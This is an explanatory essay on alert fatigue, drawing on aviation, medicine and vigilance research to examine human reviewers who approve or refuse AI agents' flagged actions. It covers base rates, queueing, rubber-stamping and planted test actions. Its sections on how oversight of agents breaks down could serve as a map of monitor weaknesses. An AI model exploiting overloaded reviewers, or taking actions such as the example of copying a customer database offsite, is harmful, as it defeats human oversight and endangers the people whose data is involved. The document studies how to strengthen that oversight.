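# Alert fatigue and overloaded human reviewers: evidence from aviation, medicine and security, and its use in overseeing AI agents

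## What alert fatigue means, and the arithmetic behind it

Alert fatigue is a decline in how quickly, how often or how carefully people respond to alerts, which observers attribute to an excess of alerts. An alert is any signal meant to make a person look at something or make a decision. Hospitals call the problem alarm fatigue. Nurses, pilots, control-room operators and security analysts all experienced it before people began reviewing permission requests from AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps.

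A reviewer at a software company might spend her day approving or refusing a coding agent's actions. An automated guard checks each action before it runs and passes the suspicious ones to her, which is called an escalation. The guard flags an attempt to read a password file, but the file turns out to be a template with no passwords in it. This is a false alarm, because the condition the alert reports is absent. Next the guard flags a command that deletes a folder. The alert is correct but non-actionable, meaning it calls for no response, because the folder holds only downloaded packages that anyone can fetch again. She approves both actions, and each time she overrides the alert, meaning she dismisses it and lets the action go ahead. Approving a command that copied the customer database to a stranger's server would also be an override, and the log would record it in the same way.

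Engineers call the reviewer a "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses the term for people who take part in a system's operation by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. The paper traces the term to aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where they authorise consequential acts; and to machine learning, where their answers become training data.

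Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, compares two guards for the same agent, one that escalates five actions a day and one that escalates five hundred. He argues that the second may be more dangerous, because by the three-hundredth harmless request the reviewer is clicking from habit, though he expects most people would call it safer. He supports this with a simulation in which the reviewer makes no errors up to a set number of cases, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case, down to a floor of 20%. Turan says that he assumed this curve and did not fit it to data from real reviewers.

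### Four outcomes and a threshold

An action is dangerous or safe, and the guard either flags it or lets it through, so there are four possible outcomes. Flagging a dangerous action is a hit, and letting one through is a miss. Flagging a safe action is a false alarm, and letting one through is a correct rejection. The false alarm count also includes non-actionable alerts. The reviewer's decisions have the same four outcomes, so refusing a dangerous action is a hit and approving one is a miss.

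Most guards give each action a risk score and flag those at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous actions but raises more false alarms. On a deliberately difficult set of 125 agent actions, Turan found that the guard had to flag practically every action to catch all the dangerous ones. A threshold of 10 out of 100 sent 88% of the safe actions to the reviewer, and a threshold of 35 sent 26%.

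Two percentages describe how well a guard does, and people often confuse them. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous actions that the guard flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that turn out to be true. (In signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that studies how observers tell signals from noise, "sensitivity" means something else: a quantity written d′ that measures how well the observer separates the two kinds of case, wherever the threshold sits. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as overseers, uses the word that way.)

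Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions a day and 10 of them are dangerous. The guard flags 90% of the dangerous ones. The table shows a day's work if the guard also flags 1% or 5% of the safe ones.

| | 1% of safe actions flagged | 5% of safe actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 9 | 9 |
| Misses | 1 | 1 |
| False alarms | about 100 | about 500 |
| Correct rejections | about 9,890 | about 9,490 |
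| Flags to review | about 109 | about 509 |
| Positive predictive value | 8% | 2% |
| Review time at 2 minutes a flag | 3.6 hours | 17 hours |

A guard that errs on one safe action in a hundred sounds excellent, and eleven of its twelve flags are still false. The reason is the base rate, the share of all actions that are truly dangerous. Here it is one in a thousand, so a small percentage of the safe actions swamps a large percentage of the dangerous ones. With base rate *b*, sensitivity *s* and false-alarm rate *f*:

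$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{b\,s}{b\,s + (1-b)\,f}$$

When *b* is tiny, lowering *f* raises predictive value far more than improving sensitivity does. Perfect sensitivity would raise the first guard's predictive value only from 8% to 9%, while cutting its false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about software that watches computers for break-ins. It begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

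In the same example, suppose the risk scores of safe and dangerous actions follow bell curves of equal width. If the company loosens the first guard's threshold until it flags 5% of safe actions, sensitivity rises from 90% to about 97.5%. The guard then catches roughly three more dangerous actions every four days, but adds 400 reviews every day.

### When flags arrive faster than anyone can read them

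Reviewing 509 flags a day at two minutes each takes about seventeen hours. A reviewer who does nothing else for eight hours clears 240, leaving 269. After twenty working days the backlog is about 5,400 flags, about 95 of them true, and a new flag waits more than 22 working days for review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for rationing human review of AI output, gives the general rule that the backlog grows without bound if the long-run average of arriving work exceeds capacity. The delay follows from Little's law, a basic result about queues, under which the average wait equals the backlog divided by the rate at which people clear it.

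An office may never see this backlog, because the reviewer can speed up. To finish 509 flags in eight hours, she has about 57 seconds for each. The queue stays short, but she reads each flag less carefully, which no dashboard shows.

Reviews can also back up before arrivals reach capacity, because flags come in bunches. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, applies a standard queueing formula to escalations. If flags reach the example's reviewer at random times through the day and reviews average two minutes, the formula gives an average wait of under two minutes at 109 flags a day. The wait rises to 18 minutes at 216 flags, which is 90% of her capacity, and to about an hour and a half at 235. *SARC* adds that a review comes too late to help if the wait outlasts the time in which someone could still undo the action, which can't be judged from the size of the queue alone.

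Two minutes per flag is probably too low an estimate. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of offices that hand work to AI, counts all the human attention a task takes, including rework when review misses errors. If each of the nine true flags takes half an hour to sort out, that adds 4.5 hours to the day, more than the first guard's whole reviewing load.

### Five explanations under one name

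Arithmetic shows when careful review becomes impossible, but it doesn't explain why people who do have time still let true alerts go by. The term "fatigue" doesn't explain this well either. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found no agreed definition of alarm fatigue and 27 ways of measuring it. Their working definition combines sensory overload, emotional strain and desensitisation. Reviewers' own accounts don't settle the cause either. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) blamed time pressure, fatigue or information overload when they gave up reviewing an agent's requests. The term covers at least five separate explanations, which call for different remedies.

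The simplest explanation for alert fatigue is that reviewers have too little time. If so, their responses should get worse as alerts per hour go up and recover as soon as the load drops, whatever the share of true alerts. More reviewers, fewer alerts or a slower agent would all help.

People watching for rare events lose vigilance and detect fewer of them as the hours pass, even if they get few alerts and have plenty of time for each. Errors from this cause should rise through a shift and fall after a break. The remedy is to rotate reviewers, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend for people who oversee agents. Cutting the number of flags would do little to help, and could leave reviewers with even less to hold their attention.

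Habituation is the weakening of a response to a signal through repetition, and it would happen even if every alert were true. A new alert should get a strong response, then a weaker one each month, and a strong one again after its appearance changes. Designers who think habituation causes alert fatigue retire old alerts and vary the look of the others. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a systematic review, quotes one definition of alert fatigue that says doctors respond less because repeated exposure has desensitised them. Anyone who uses that definition assumes the cause before collecting any data.

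Reviewers may also be giving flags less attention because so few are true, which is a sensible use of their time if the share is below one in fifty. But they then respond more slowly or less often to true alerts as well, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. If this explanation is right, responses depend on the positive predictive value even when reviewers have time to spare, and they recover once the guard has improved for long enough that people believe it. The remedy is then better detection, and telling reviewers to concentrate harder is close to useless. Axelsson expected this of security staff. He believed that with 100 false alarms and two real intrusions a day, an officer might manage to check everything, but nobody would care by then when the alarm went off. He noted that nobody had yet run the experiment in computer security.

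Automation bias means accepting a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It doesn't depend on repetition or tiredness, so it can occur on the first case a reviewer sees. If automation bias is the cause, the reviewer's errors should match the machine's and become less frequent when she cannot see its recommendation. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI systems that write, defend and test software, therefore recommends that reviewers record a judgement before seeing the recommendation. A reviewer overseeing agents may refuse too much if she defers to the guard, or approve too much if she defers to the agent's account of its own plan. From outside, those excess approvals look like the cry-wolf effect, but they come from too much trust in the agent, whereas the cry-wolf effect comes from too little trust in the guard.

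Few studies have tested these explanations against each other outside the laboratory. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) did so with the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. It found no sign of habituation, as acceptance of six newly launched reminders did not decline over the months. (An earlier study it cites did find a decline, from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks, in responses to alerts that recruited patients for a clinical trial.) Clinicians with the most patients or visits did not accept fewer alerts either. But the likelihood of acceptance fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% with each five-point rise in the share of repeats for the same patient. Ancker and colleagues class this as cognitive overload from uninformative alerts. It fits reasonable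 discounting at least as well, since a repeat rarely tells a doctor anything new and the number of patients or visits made no difference.

The mixture may also change from hour to hour. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* mostly described fatigue that came with time pressure or certain types of alert, and none felt fatigued by alerts in general.

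### Why an override rate cannot show poor review

In the earlier example of a day with 509 flags, a perfect reviewer refuses the nine dangerous actions and approves the other 500, an approval rate of 98.2%. A reviewer who approves everything unread has a rate of 100%. A reviewer who refuses nine flags at random also approves 98.2%, but on most days stops none of the dangerous actions.

Real decisions show the same ambiguity. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) had a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse review the patient records behind 382 drug alerts in a Seoul emergency department. Doctors had overridden 355 of them, or 92.9%. That high rate alone doesn't establish alert fatigue, because only 28 of the alerts were relevant to the patient and the panel judged 340 of the overrides justified. But doctors also overrode 15 of the 28 relevant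 alerts, more than half.

Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. The panel judged 353 of the doctors' 382 responses appropriate, but a doctor who ignored every alert would have been right 354 times. The exact figures deserve some caution because Park and colleagues drew their sample from 20 alerts that doctors often overrode, and the raters' agreement was only moderate about the alerts and fair about the responses. The number of overrides also depended on the counting method. The computer log listed 182 of the 382 alerts as heeded, but at least 155 of those turned out to be overrides once the researchers included cases in which a doctor ordered the same drug again within 48 hours.

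*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts and reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (Xie, Liu and He, 2026) lists innocent reasons for an override: the alert may be too unspecific, a duplicate, a known exception or badly timed, or the override may be a sound clinical decision. Approval rates for AI agents are similarly ambiguous. According to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced users of one coding agent switched on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

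Judging a reviewer therefore requires knowing how each decision turned out, which the company may learn late or never. To get around this, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting known bad actions among the real requests and counting how many the reviewer stops. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds an easier check. If a machine is known to make errors and its operator never overrides it, the operator is not reviewing. This check exposes a reviewer who approves everything but not one who refuses at random. The "right-reason hit" measure in *Beyond Accuracy* would expose both, because it credits an overseer only if the refusal names the actual fault.

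All of this assumes that someone can tell which actions were dangerous. Turan had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, and label the same 125 actions. Their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the actions safe and the cautious one 45, so for dozens of actions, the pragmatic reviewer would count an alert as a false alarm when the cautious one would count it as correct.

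## Laboratory studies of watching for rare signals, from 1948

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides which signals are real, so it is clear what counts as a miss. Experimenters can also hold the workload steady while varying how rare signals are or how often alarms are false. Most of the direct evidence on the vigilance decrement and the cry-wolf effect therefore comes from laboratories.

### Mackworth's clock

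During the Second World War, British aircrews used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The operators had long training and strong reasons to try hard, yet they missed more blips the longer a watch went on, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a book on military crews. In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

Mackworth built a task that reproduced the monotony of a radar watch but few of its other features. A pointer moved around a blank white dial, one step a second, and occasionally jumped two steps. The observer had to report each double step. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 double steps in 20 minutes, or one movement in a hundred. Some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour rest between them.

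Detection fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly. People who took the half-hour rest recovered completely. Later experimenters found the same pattern of decline with many other tasks. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that the decline ends after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it occurring in the first 15.

Mackworth's other attempts to restore detection are harder to interpret. One group watched for two hours while also waiting for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Waiting for the call made them worse at detecting signals overall, but detection rose sharply when it came. Another group had a second display showing an aircraft, and Mackworth told them to be on high alert when it supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Their detection didn't improve. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*,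 a history of the field, credit the interruption for the telephone result and conclude that urging people to be attentive had no effect. The call both interrupted the observers and encouraged them, so the telephone result alone can't show which mattered, but the danger-zone result supports their reading. They add that telling observers how well they were doing could also reduce or remove the decline.

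People detect fewer signals, and detect them more slowly, when the harmless events between signals come faster, even if the share of events that are signals stays the same. They also do worse when events come at irregular intervals, probably because they cannot rest between them.

### Why detection falls

A falling detection rate has at least two possible causes. The observer may have become worse at telling signals from other events, or she may now want stronger evidence before she reports one. Signal detection theory calls the evidence she requires her criterion, and it separates the two causes by looking at false alarms as well as hits. With hit rate *H* and false-alarm rate *F*:

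$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Suppose an observer starts a watch with 84% hits and 16% false alarms, which makes d′ equal to 2. An hour later, her hits have fallen to 69%. If her false alarms have fallen to 7%, d′ is still 2 and she has only become stricter about reporting a signal. If they are still at 16%, d′ has fallen to 1.5 and she is discriminating less well.

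Researchers using the theory soon disagreed about whether observers became worse at discriminating signals during a watch. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory reported in 1963 that observers became stricter about reporting a signal but discriminated as well as before. In the same year, Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found a clear fall in d′ when observers watched a clock hand for occasional pauses. Raja Parasuraman later proposed a way to reconcile such results. In one of his experiments, listeners heard a sound 15 or 30 times a minute. Some had to notice a tone buried in a burst of noise, so each sound contained all the information they needed. Others had to notice when a tone was slightly louder than usual, which meant comparing it with a remembered standard. Hits and false alarms fell in every condition, but d′ fell only for listeners who had to judge loudness at the faster rate.

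A later analysis contradicted that rule. See and colleagues pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992, and found that sensitivity fell in the great majority, including many slow tasks and tasks that needed no comparison with memory. Thomson and colleagues have since argued that many of these losses are artefacts. People make almost no false alarms in an easy task. If their true false-alarm rate drops from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand, a session with a few hundred events is too short to show the change. The experimenter sees only the fall in hits, so the calculated sensitivity drops even if the person's real sensitivity has not.

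To demonstrate this, Thomson and colleagues asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals. For one group, they mixed in tempting wrong answers, which were words for other creatures. Sensitivity seemed to fall over the session when they counted every non-target word, but when they compared the targets only with the tempting words, just the criterion had changed. Klein and Feltmate accept that the artefact exists but think Thomson and colleagues overreach, because they ignore large parts of the older literature.

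More recent work adds a third cause, the lapse, in which the observer isn't attending at all. Experimenters can detect lapses by varying the strength of the signal, since a person who misses an unmistakable signal was probably not attending to it. Klein and Feltmate describe one study of this kind that found weaker discrimination, a stricter criterion and more lapses. When other researchers applied the method to a large existing data set, the evidence for weaker discrimination disappeared and they found evidence of lapses instead. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, report that only the stricter criterion and the lapses have held up in later studies. Weaker discrimination may still be real in fast, difficult tasks, but it is now the least certain of the three causes. *Beyond detection rate*, a 2025 paper on method, criticizes vigilance researchers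 for still relying on detection rates, which can't separate any of these causes.

The right remedy depends on why people miss signals. A brighter or clearer signal helps people who can't tell signals from non-signals, but it does much less for people who have stopped looking. They need a rest or an interruption.

Signal detection theory describes the stricter criterion but doesn't explain it. One explanation, called probability matching, is that observers learn how rare the signals are. They begin by expecting too many, report too many, and cut back until their reports are about as frequent as the signals. Craig found strong support for this explanation in the results of 30 published studies. If he is right, part of what looks like tiredness is observers learning the true base rate. Someone who knew the base rate from the start might show no decline, but only because she would miss as many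 signals at the beginning as others miss by the end.

### Alarms that are sometimes false

Mackworth's observers had no alarm to help them, whereas a reviewer who sees only the cases a guard has flagged must decide how much to trust the guard. Shlomo Breznitz studied false warnings in *Cry Wolf* (1984). In his experiments, he threatened volunteers with an electric shock and then cancelled it, and the next threat frightened them less. However, a person can be less afraid of a warning and still check it.

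Bliss and colleagues measured how often people acted on alarms of varying reliability while working on another task. Most people answered alarms at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true. This is probability matching again, and it makes sense only if people can tell which alarms are more likely to be true. Suppose they can't, and a quarter of alarms are true. Someone who answers a quarter of them at random makes the right choice 62.5% of the time, whereas ignoring every alarm would be right 75% of the time. She also misses three-quarters of the real emergencies, and she would catch them all by answering every alarm.

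Joachim Meyer separated two kinds of trust that such experiments had treated as one. Compliance is acting when the alert sounds, and reliance is getting on with other work while it is silent, assuming all is well. False alarms should reduce compliance, and misses should reduce reliance. Lowering an alert's threshold should therefore make people slower to respond to it but freer to concentrate on other work while it is silent.

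In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe tested this prediction with student pilots. Each pilot used a joystick to hold a cursor inside a target, as a stand-in for flying, while a small display showed nearby aircraft. An alert went off when the system predicted that an aircraft would come within three miles. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, 80 in each condition, and about half were on course for a conflict. In the first experiment, the basic alert missed 10 conflicts and raised 10 false alarms. In the second, with a lower threshold, it missed 4 and raised 16. Each experiment had twelve pilots.

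The pilots with more false alarms did better on most measures. Their sensitivity (d′) in spotting conflicts was 3.38, against 1.89 for the other group, and their tracking error was about 11% lower. The only sign of a cry-wolf effect was a delay of about a second in some conditions, and the overall difference was not significant. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that the delay may have helped, because a developing conflict becomes easier to judge, but they say they can't fully explain such a large gain. The comparison also rests on two separate groups of twelve pilots.

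They also tested an alert with a middle level, roughly "maybe", which earlier researchers had recommended to help people divide their attention. It did not improve conflict detection overall, and in the first experiment it made tracking worse. A company that hopes a graded risk score will help reviewers cope with a guard's false alarms would need to test whether it does.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) also used a task that combined tracking and monitoring, but found that an alert prone to false alarms hurt overall performance more than one prone to misses. The false alarms lowered reliance as well as compliance, so the two kinds of trust aren't fully independent. A person who has responded to many false alarms may decide that the device is generally poor and also stop trusting it when it is silent.

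The share of true alerts helps reconcile the two results. In Wickens and Colcombe's second experiment, about 70% of alerts were true. They warn against extending their result to settings with very rare events, where that share may fall well below half. In the earlier example of a guard watching an AI agent, the share was 8% or 2%.

The same problem affects a well-known rule of thumb about how good an aid has to be. Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled earlier experiments and estimated the reliability below which people would do better with no aid. Wickens and Colcombe give the figure as about 75%, and say that people may keep depending on an aid that falls below it. Reliability here means the share of all cases that the aid gets right, so the better guard in the earlier example is 99% reliable, far above the threshold, even though most of its flags are false. The threshold comes from experiments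 in which danger was common, so meeting it doesn't show that an aid is good enough for work in which danger is rare.

### Rare targets that stay on the screen

A double step of Mackworth's clock lasted only a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that an X-ray of a suitcase stays up until the screener has finished with it. A request from an AI agent also stays up until the reviewer has finished with it. If people missed rare targets only because of brief inattention, the targets should be much easier to find in a still picture.

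Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed that people miss targets more often when the targets are rare. They asked volunteers to look for weapons and tools in artificial baggage images. When the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from roughly 7% to 30%, though the images were no harder to read. This prevalence effect can occur without hours of work or any false alarms.

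The stricter criterion is again part of the cause, since people who rarely see a target become less willing to report one. They also search differently. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of baggage screening, reports that they answer "nothing there" sooner and look directly at fewer objects in each image. Some errors may be slips of the hand. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes people getting into the habit of pressing the "absent" key and pressing it too soon.

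Later tests also found the effect in trained people, both radiologists and the US Transportation Security Administration officers who screen airport passengers, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a 2026 study. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. The 95% figure comes from undercover tests at airports. Nobody ran the same tests with common targets, so it's unclear how many of those misses were due to rarity rather than good concealment or poor training. By contrast, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no prevalence effect even among novices, possibly because its task was fairly easy.

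Most of the obvious remedies for missing rare targets have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people answer more slowly, having two people search together, and adding a more common kind of target. The only one that helped was giving people short bursts of trials with frequent targets and immediate feedback. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms, as one would expect if the bursts had made them more willing to report a target. Payment may also help a little. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) reports that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when different targets earned different rewards, though prevalence had a stronger effect.

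### Planting targets on purpose

Threat image projection, a technique used at airports, is related to those bursts. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener responds, the software reveals that the threat was artificial and records whether she caught it. Airports can then measure a hit rate, which they couldn't do with real threats because those are far too rare. The screener also gets feedback and sees threats more often.

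The method makes sense as a way to measure performance if the planted images look like real threats and there are enough of them. A screener who catches 8 out of 10 planted images could have a true hit rate from about 44% to 97%, at the 95% confidence level. For 80 out of 100, the range is about 71% to 87%. Because the threat is only a projected image, the method doesn't measure how well staff search the bag afterwards.

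The case for planted targets as a remedy is weaker. The successful bursts combined frequent targets with immediate feedback, and adding a more common target without such a burst didn't help. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people who trained with frequent signals later did better when signals became rare, which suggests that the benefit of practice can last. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets was no more sensitive than double screening, in which each image is read twice.

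Planting targets also raises prevalence only slightly unless there are many of them. In the earlier example, 9 of a reviewer's 109 daily flags were true. Planting 9 dangerous requests a day would double the number of true flags but raise their share of the total only from 8% to 15%.

### From students to working crews

Early critics doubted that Mackworth's curve applied to real watchkeeping. One of them, Elliott, noted that no decline of that form had ever appeared in studies using close simulations of radar and sonar search. Thackray, Bailey and Touchstone (1977) examined the question for the US Federal Aviation Administration in *The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance*. They had 48 male students watch a simulated air traffic control screen for two hours, with 4, 8 or 16 aircraft on it. Ten times each half-hour, an aircraft's altitude changed to 999 and stayed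 there for up to a minute.

The students missed one signal out of 1,920. With 4 or 8 aircraft, their responses didn't slow down over the session. With 16, their average response time rose because their slowest responses got slower, while their fastest hardly changed. This fits occasional lapses better than a general loss of alertness. Eye-movement recordings also support this interpretation, since later in the session students were more likely to close their eyes for a second or more.

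The amount of slowing varied between displays. Thackray and colleagues cite one experiment with up to 36 symbols in which responses slowed by about a second over three hours. In another, with 32 symbols and few signals, the average response time rose from 8 to 22 seconds in 100 minutes. An extra 14 seconds could be serious for an aircraft but would make no difference to an agent that has stopped to wait for permission.

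Laboratory results can overstate or understate the problem in real work. Students with nothing at stake may give up sooner than trained staff, and real operators can often check an alert against other information, which may be why a later field test found no cry-wolf effect among air traffic controllers. But experiments may also understate the problem, because hardly any last as long as a working week or use events as rare as real disasters. Wickens and Colcombe list the high rate of conflicts among the limits of their study. Later experiments have tested vigilance in simulated cyber defence, but even longer or more realistic tasks don't reproduce months without an event.

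Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, connected this research to automation in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Designers automate a process because they think a machine will run it better than a person, and then ask a person to watch the machine for failures, which is close to the task Mackworth's observers found so hard. Operators must also take over when something goes wrong, which is when the work is hardest, even though automation has left them little practice at it. Bainbridge argued that adding an alarm doesn't fully solve the problem, because someone still has to notice if the alarm stops working.

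## Warnings in cockpits, control towers and industrial control rooms, from the 1970s

### Ground-proximity warnings

In the early 1970s, a crew could fly an undamaged airliner into a hill or the sea without any alarm going off. Investigators call this controlled flight into terrain. After an airliner hit a power-line cable near Gulfport, Mississippi, in 1971, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) asked for a device to warn crews when they were too low. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, replied that existing instruments were adequate if crews stayed disciplined. The NTSB asked again after two more accidents, one of which killed all 75 people on board. The NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000) recounts this exchange. In 1974 the FAA required the major US airlines to have ground proximity warning systems.

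The system uses a radio altimeter to measure the aircraft's height above the ground and works out how fast the gap is closing. It also uses airspeed, descent rate and the position of the landing gear and flaps. Because the altimeter points downwards, the system can't detect a cliff in front of the aircraft. US government researchers at the Volpe Center assumed the system gave crews 12 to 15 seconds to react.

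The Volpe researchers examined nine airline accidents from 1985 to 1995 and concluded that the warning equipment should have prevented four of them. In two, the equipment was disconnected or faulty. In the other two it worked, but the crews coordinated poorly and didn't pull up decisively. Frequent false warnings could lead crews to switch off the equipment or hesitate, but four accidents aren't enough to show that they did so here.

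The enhanced system, which went on sale in 1996, compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of terrain and runways, so it can detect terrain ahead. Accurate maps were hard to find, and Flight Safety Australia's profile of the engineer behind both systems, *Don Bateman*, reports that his team used First World War maps of Germany before the Russian government sold them a formerly secret military database. The Volpe researchers estimated that the enhanced system would have given at least 20 seconds' more warning in seven of the nine accidents. In March 2000 the FAA extended the requirement to most turbine aircraft with six or more passenger seats, according to NBAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems*.

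Even terrain warning systems that used a map gave mostly false warnings. FlightGlobal reported that the UK regulator had found crews could expect about 26 terrain alerts per million flights, with seven false warnings for every genuine one. That is a positive predictive value of about 12%, and the regulator feared that the false warnings would make pilots react more slowly. But few pilots would hear enough alerts to get used to them. A pilot who makes 15,000 flights in a career would expect 0.4 alerts at that rate, or 0.9 at the higher rate in 2005 data from Honeywell, the manufacturer. Any loss of trust would have to come from colleagues' stories, training or other cockpit alerts.

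Errors in the map caused about two-thirds of the unwanted warnings, according to Bateman. If the map lacks a runway, a normal landing there looks like a descent into the ground. Darby (2012), in *À la Mode*, describes a Honeywell analysis of more than 18 million flights, in which missing runways accounted for almost half the alerts based on the map. Bateman said that database-related warnings were rarest in North America and western Europe, where Honeywell had been correcting the map for ten years. This pattern suggests that better data reduced false alarms. Better positioning and newer software also helped. In the Honeywell analysis, 98% of the alerts for closing too fast on terrain came from aircraft that had older software or lacked satellite positioning or an improved altitude calculation, though that figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of flights those aircraft made.

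In the Honeywell analysis, pilots most often responded after two seconds, whether the alert was a mild "too low, terrain" or an urgent "terrain, pull up". The analysts had expected the urgent wording to produce faster and more frequent responses. These results aren't good evidence against a cry-wolf effect, because recording stopped ten seconds after each alert and missed late responses. The data also didn't include the weather, and procedures may allow a pilot who can see the ground in clear daylight to carry on.

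Suppressing false warnings can also cause a system to miss real dangers. Every landing brings an aircraft close to the ground, so an older version of the ground-proximity warning software stopped giving warnings within one nautical mile of the runway. A Mexicana Airbus using that version clipped power lines 0.6 miles from the runway at Zacatecas, Mexico, and the crew received no alert. A free upgrade that reduced the distance to a quarter of a mile was already available.

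### The missing altitude warning at Guam

On 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 crashed into Nimitz Hill, about three miles from the airport at Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. It was night, with rain in the area. The radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service, so the crew had to descend in steps, and the captain went below two of the required altitudes too early.

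A ground-based system called the minimum safe altitude warning could have detected this. It compares an aircraft's current and predicted altitude with the lowest safe altitude for the area. If either is too low, it alerts an air traffic controller, who can have the crew warned by radio. The FAA installed the system at Guam in 1990 to cover the area within 55 nautical miles of the radar, but controllers believed it gave too many false alerts.

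In March 1993, FAA technicians prepared software that blocked every alert within 54 nautical miles, which left the system covering only a ring one mile wide, less than 4% of the original area. The change took effect in February 1995. The NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) says that the Guam facility, the FAA's regional office and its technical centre had reportedly agreed on this as a temporary measure, but that the agreement was never documented. The FAA later couldn't explain its specific reasons for the change.

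FAA inspectors at Guam noted the blocked alerts in July 1995, but only as an "informational" item that required no follow-up. A new version of the software in April 1996 kept the block, and the next inspection report, a year later, didn't mention it. Bainbridge had warned that someone must notice when an alarm stops working, but although the inspectors noticed, nobody was responsible for restoring the alerts.

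After the crash, investigators ran the flight through the system with its original settings, and it raised an alert 64 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that this was enough time to prevent the accident, and listed the FAA's decision to block the alerts as a contributing factor. The probable cause was that the captain briefed and flew the approach poorly and the other two crew members failed to monitor him.

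In those 64 seconds, a radar controller in another facility would have had to pass the alert to the airport tower, which was in radio contact with the crew, and the tower would have had to warn them. For the first eight seconds, the radar controller would have been on the telephone to a controller in Oakland. He wasn't watching the flight, although he was supposed to be. A separate system did show a silent alert on another of his screens, from six seconds before the crash until at least 23 seconds after it, but he realised that an aircraft was missing only after the tower asked about it some eight minutes later. A warning sound might have caught his attention.

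The crew also had warnings in the cockpit from an older type of ground-proximity system, which called out "one thousand", "five hundred" and "minimums" as the aircraft descended. Pilots hear these calls on normal landings too, so they signal danger only to someone who knows how high the aircraft should be at that point. The flight engineer answered "five hundred" with a surprised "eh?" but carried on with the landing checklist. Nine seconds before impact the system warned of the descent rate, and the first officer said "sink rate okay". Three seconds later he called for the crew to abandon the landing. The NTSB calculated that the aircraft would probably have cleared the hill by about 450 feet if the crew had abandoned the landing at the "minimums" call. False alarms don't seem to explain the crew's response. The NTSB found that the captain was tired, confused about the guidance beam, and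 expecting to see the runway at any moment.

Seventeen days after the crash, the FAA restored the altitude warning at Guam, with its settings adjusted to reduce false alerts. Controllers still got about 18 nuisance alerts a day, but the quick repair suggests that the FAA could have reduced them earlier without blocking almost all alerts. The FAA then checked all 193 sites that had the system. At Fayetteville, North Carolina, the settings didn't match a newly installed radar, and test flights at Florence, South Carolina, found another area where alerts were blocked, which nobody had known about.

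In September 1999, FAA management mistakenly believed that the Guam tower was receiving an audible alert. The tower had the equipment, but the NTSB learned in October that no alert would sound there because the radar facility never transferred electronic responsibility for arriving aircraft. The FAA corrected this later that month.

### Controllers who act before the alert

The Board's conclusion about the 64 seconds assumes that a controller used to false alerts would still have acted on a true one. Its later investigations gave reason to doubt this. In 2006 the Board cited 11 accident investigations in which controllers had not noticed an alert or had not responded properly. But these accidents don't show how often controllers respond properly, or whether false alerts caused the failures.

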